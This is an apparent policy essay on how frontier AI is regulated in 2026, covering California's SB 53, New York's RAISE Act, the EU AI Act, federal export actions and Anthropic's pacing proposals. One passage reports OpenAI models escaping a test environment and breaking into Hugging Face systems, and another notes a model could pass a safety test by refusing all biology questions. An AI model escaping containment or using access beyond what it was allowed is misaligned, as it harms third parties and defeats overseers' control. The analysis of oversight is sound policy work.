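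New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have gone further, by barring developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the final version dropped the ban. Illinois passed its own law in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

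The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a set level of safety. A developer that signs the Act's code of practice must state in advance how much risk it will accept in four areas: biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It must then show the AI Office that each new model stays within those limits. The developer proposes the limits, but the AI Office can test the model itself, order changes, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, but the Act binds both.

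SB 53 caps the fine for one violation at $1 million, which was less than an hour of Anthropic's revenue in late 2025, when the company was earning about $10 billion a year. The EU's maximum fine for Anthropic would have been $300 million. California's cap was originally $10 million, but amendments reduced it, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly.

### The first disputes

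No company appears to have been fined yet under any of these laws. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. A law that enforces a company's own plan naturally leads to disputes over what the plan means rather than whether the model is safe.

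A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI reported the incident to the European AI Office, and that state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. One likely reason is another of the California amendments, which limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Under SB 53, a model's escape generally counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a break-in that physically hurts nobody can fall outside the rule, even though regulators would want the warning.

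California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August, served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued in mid-November. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It also accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

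No court has ruled on these allegations. The suit calls OpenAI a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance is a centuries-old legal claim that states have also used against polluters and opioid makers. If the claim succeeds, labs will have a duty to outsiders that no AI statute spells out, but they will learn how far it extends only after something has gone wrong.

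### Federal power without a federal rule

No federal law sets a safety baseline for frontier models. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary arrangement under which labs would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that labs now face a licensing system in practice.

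These events show that the government can stop a release within days, which NHTSA could never do with a new car design. The export law largely exempts such decisions from the usual requirements of public comment and court review. The exemption makes the process fast, but labs can't tell in advance what they must do to pass, and outsiders can't tell whether officials acted on evidence or on a grudge. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, which would make it hard for firms to use the framework as a shared baseline.

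The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, which became public on September 30, could lead to claims of unfair practices as well as deception. Unfairness is harder to prove for catastrophic risks, because the FTC has to show substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid, and the victims of an AI-assisted attack may not be consumers of the product. The agency also usually can't fine a company for a first violation of either kind. It normally obtains an order governing the company's future conduct and seeks fines if the company breaks it.

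Several bills would create firmer duties. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to put their most advanced models through an Energy Department testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that refuse. A separate bill from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin would let people sue AI developers under federal product-liability law. Neither has passed, and any pending bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

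Democrats will then control both houses, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader has called AI a top priority. But President Trump can veto whatever they pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees this as a reason to write light-touch rules that the president might sign. Experts interviewed for *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) disagreed about whether enough Republicans would support anything stricter.

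### Why a rule might stop labs cutting corners

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, made the case for a minimum safety standard in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*. In his example, Company A spends six months testing a model for safety, while Company B spends three, launches first and takes A's customers. Company A then tests its next model for only three months, and before long both companies are down to one. No company wants to cause harm, Bores writes, but "a race to market punishes them for being reasonable". A minimum that binds both companies removes the advantage of skipping tests.

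Bores cites New York's data-security rules as proof that this works. The state has required financial firms to run cybersecurity programmes since 2017, its attorney general has won settlements from companies that broke its data-security rules, and Wall Street has not moved away. This is good evidence that a state can enforce such rules without driving out an industry, but weaker evidence that the rules improve safety, because settlements don't show that breaches became rarer.

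The final RAISE Act also does little about the race that Bores describes. It sets no minimum testing time, so A can still cut its tests to one month if its published plan allows that. The ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, which Bores listed among the bill's main duties, might have stopped A from cutting them too far, but New York removed it.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei used to favour disclosure laws and now wants much stronger regulation. He explains in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the dangers were too vague in 2023 and 2024 to write a good law. A rule written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, so Anthropic supported SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as ways to gather evidence. Amodei argues that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ended that period. He proposes regulating AI models somewhat as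 the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, and he went further in November.

| | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before release, through outside tests | Also whenever a lab starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally |
| Who tests | A government agency or private bodies that it authorises | Much the same, including simulated attacks on the lab's security |
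| What the government could block | Release | Release, training and internal use |
| Outside evaluators in the lab | None | Yes, with roughly the access of an employee |
| AI that improves AI | Test for it | Also wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one |
| Overall pace | No limit | Block models that reach set abilities without matching safeguards |

Both versions would limit the government's discretion. The June essay restricts the blocking power to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up those dangers, and it includes protection against political favouritism. The November version has a slightly wider list but would require a defined administrative process. Two days after the June essay, the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic without such a process. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter, observes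 that the November plan comes close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a model before anyone outside the lab had used it.

The waiting period is the clearest example of why a lab might want a law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry, while Anthropic has adopted only 14. If a lab finished a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of research about 12% of the time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would do so 50 to 75% of the time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is that small,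 a lab that waited three months alone could lose most of its lead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still defends the race to the top. As an example, he says that Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them to join, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. But he warns against relying on self-regulation, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. OpenAI's leaders published a similar essay the same day, calling for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh points out that OpenAI's essay gives government no role and has no enforcement.

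### Who gains from a mandate

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". Capture happens when an industry gains control of its own regulation and uses it for its own benefit. The charge is plausible because leading labs can afford lawyers and testers, know more than any official about how to test a model, and would probably help write the tests. A rule based on what they already do would cost them little and could keep out a rival with a cheaper method.

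People who want regulation share this worry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning when it asked everyone to slow down. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) says the president is foolish to reject regulation, but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

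Two parts of Amodei's plan count against the charge. A firm that wanted protection would probably ask for one federal standard that overrode state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei instead wants states to stay free to go further in most areas, and he says obeying the law should not protect a company from paying for harm it causes. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The speed limit is harder to judge. The leading lab would lose the most from it, because that lab has the best model to put to work, but the limit might also give rivals less chance to catch up.

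The plan for evaluators inside labs is more exposed to capture. Amodei compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a CNBC interview in which the banking-law scholar Julie Andersen Hill responds that bank examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business, replace its managers or even close. The evaluators in Amodei's September plan could only investigate and report. Hill thinks they look like an internal compliance department if the lab also picks them and can ignore their findings. The November plan partly addresses this by giving the government the power to block models.

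Even strong examiners can grow too close to the firms they watch, as Hill says bank examiners have. This will be hard to avoid in AI because the pool of experts is so small. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) is a Carnegie Endowment report by thirteen writers on how California should implement SB 53. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the state agency that receives labs' incident reports, and an adviser listed in the report has joined OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, but they are a good reason for the government to choose and pay the testers, perhaps through a fee on every lab.

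Small firms have a related complaint, because compliance costs don't shrink with the company. If a safety plan, outside tests and lawyers cost $5 million a year (a made-up figure), that is 1% of a $500 million revenue and 0.05% of a $10 billion one. Lawmakers have responded mainly with exemptions. SB 53 gives lighter duties to developers with less than $500 million in revenue. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's June proposal would cover only models above 10²⁵ operations from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

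These thresholds protect nearly all small firms, but they measure a company's size, and a small company's model can be dangerous too. A start-up with a billion dollars from investors and no sales is exempt from SB 53's main duties, though the research-spending test in Anthropic's version would cover it. Training methods also improve, so a model below the threshold today may have abilities that only models above it had two years ago. Regulators can lower the threshold in response, but then it covers more small firms. A threshold based on what a model can do would match the danger more closely, but somebody would have to test small firms' models to find out which ones cross it.

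### Tests that are not ready

A bad test does more damage as law than as a pledge, because every firm has to design for it, as carmakers did with the first air-bag test. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers say that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. The writers think SB 53 can reduce both risks, since it lets companies design their own precautions and gives officials evidence to write better rules later.

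Anthropic's record strengthens this objection. The company dropped its promise to pause partly because its own tests were inconclusive, yet four months later it asked Congress to let the government block models based on such tests. Amodei's argument that the dangers are now obvious doesn't resolve this, because a danger can be obvious while the tests for it are still poor.

A law can account for poor safety tests in two ways. It can make the lab prove that a model is safe enough, so that an unclear result delays the release. Drug companies work under this kind of rule, but applied to AI, it would have kept some harmless models off the market. Alternatively, the law can require an agency to keep revising the test. SB 53 has a modest version of this. According to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, the state's technology department must recommend each year, starting by January 2027,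 whether to update the law's definitions. The legislature must then pass any update, which is slower than letting the department make the change itself.

Regulators also need enough staff to run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, before each release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline, so understaffing would make the requirement a formality.

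### Developers outside the rule

An American law can't directly control what a Chinese company trains in China, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. If American labs have to slow down or refuse more requests while foreign labs don't, customers and criminals may both switch to the foreign models. The United States would then lose some of its lead and gain little safety.

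Amodei's answer is to combine domestic rules with tighter controls on chips, a ban on China using American data centres remotely, and better protection of model weights. Amodei also wants to stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that a slowdown in the US would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less worth stealing. How much it would slow China depends on how heavily Chinese labs rely on American ones, which nobody outside the Chinese labs knows.

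Rules on what can be sold in a market also apply to foreign developers, a point critics sometimes overlook. The EU's law covers any large model offered in Europe, wherever its developer is, just as a Japanese car has to meet American standards to be sold in America. This works well for companies that want European customers, but poorly for anonymous copies on file-sharing sites. With those copies, a rule on American labs mostly gives others time to prepare. If a freely downloadable model gains the same dangerous ability nine months after the American ones, hospitals and software companies could use those nine months to fix flaws, and governments could stock vaccines.

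### When the minimum becomes the maximum

Economic models differ on whether a minimum standard pushes the best firms to improve or lets them relax. In the car industry, automatic brakes kept getting better while the pledge's test stayed the same. SB 53 creates a different problem. It fines a lab for breaking its own plan, so a lab can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. It gave other reasons, and nobody has shown that the law influenced it, but any lab's lawyers would probably advise removing such a promise.

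California's requirement to explain changes puts some pressure on a lab that wants to weaken its plan. A better remedy is to set minimum contents for every plan, so that a lab can't reduce its legal risk by promising nothing. The EU's code partly does this by naming four risks that every plan has to cover.

A federal minimum can also limit what states require. If Congress passed a weak standard and barred states from adding to it, SB 53 and the RAISE Act could become unenforceable. Parekh recounts that the president signed an order in late 2025 to curtail state AI laws, but that states kept passing them because an order can't repeal a state law by itself. Supporters of a single standard have a fair point about the cost of complying with fifty different ones, but so far the state laws on frontier AI are much alike, and a lab can meet most of their requirements with one document.

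### Four ways to write the same rule

The objections apply more strongly to some kinds of rule than to others. A government that wants every frontier model to resist requests for help with biological weapons could prescribe a safeguard, set a performance test, require disclosure, or make labs pay for the harm.

| Approach | What the rule requires | How a lab could comply and still be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
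| Prescribed safeguard | A separate filter that reads every request and answer | It installs a weak filter |
| Performance test | Licensed testers try to get dangerous help and mostly fail | Criminals use a trick the testers did not try |
| Disclosure | Published plans, test results and incidents | It truthfully publishes bad results |
| Liability or insurance | Payment to victims, with insurance to cover it | It owes more than it can pay, or nobody traces the attack to it |

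A rule that prescribes a filter is the easiest kind of baseline to enforce, because an inspector only has to check that the filter is running. Anthropic and OpenAI already use such filters, so the rule would mainly spread what leading firms do, and car mandates have worked best when they did the same. But a lab that found a better method, such as removing dangerous biology from the training data, would still have to run the filter. The rule also can't work for models that people download, since they can leave the filter out. A government would have to exempt those models or stop developers from releasing the most capable ones.

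A performance test lets the lab choose its own method, but the pass mark is hard to set. If testers make 300 independent attempts and all fail, they can be 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than 1% of the time. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 attempts. Even that covers only the kinds of attempt they made, and a criminal who finds one reliable trick can use it every time. A better measure might be how many hours skilled attackers need to find such a trick. The test should also include ordinary biology questions, or a lab could pass by making its model refuse every biology question.

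The testers would need a good deal of access. The same Chinese report quotes Albert Ziegler, whose company tests unreleased models for the big labs, as saying that outside questioning can reveal whether a model is able to do something dangerous. To judge the whole system, testers may also need to see its instructions, security controls and logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes several levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking. A law could require a higher level as models become more capable.

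Disclosure is the cheapest approach and the least likely to make a bad test a lasting legal requirement, but it relies on someone reacting to what the lab publishes. Customers have little reason to react, but journalists, investors and legislators might. The lab also has to leave out the most useful details, because a list of the requests that got past its filter would help an attacker. It could give the full results to a regulator in confidence, as California requires for some assessments of models that labs use internally.

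Liability requires no test, and in principle it makes the lab weigh the harm to strangers. But a biological attack could cost far more than any company could pay. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a lab without a good safeguard has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that does $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $50 million a year, so a safeguard that removed the danger for $30 million a year would be worth buying. But if the lab has only $100 billion to lose, its expected liability is $10 million a year, and it saves money by not buying the safeguard.

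Compulsory insurance narrows that gap, because insurers would inspect labs and charge careless ones more. A 1957 law requires American nuclear plants to carry liability insurance, though it also limits what their owners can owe. But insurers price most risks from past claims, and there are none for AI-assisted biological attacks. They would probably refuse to cover the largest losses or charge every lab about the same, so premiums would give careless labs little reason to improve.

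Governments can combine these approaches, and for biological weapons they probably should. They could require filters now on models that run on a lab's own computers, while testers use confidential results from the labs to develop a performance test that could later replace the requirement. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and the two work well together here because a lab that passed the test but knew of a way around its filter would still have to defend itself in court.
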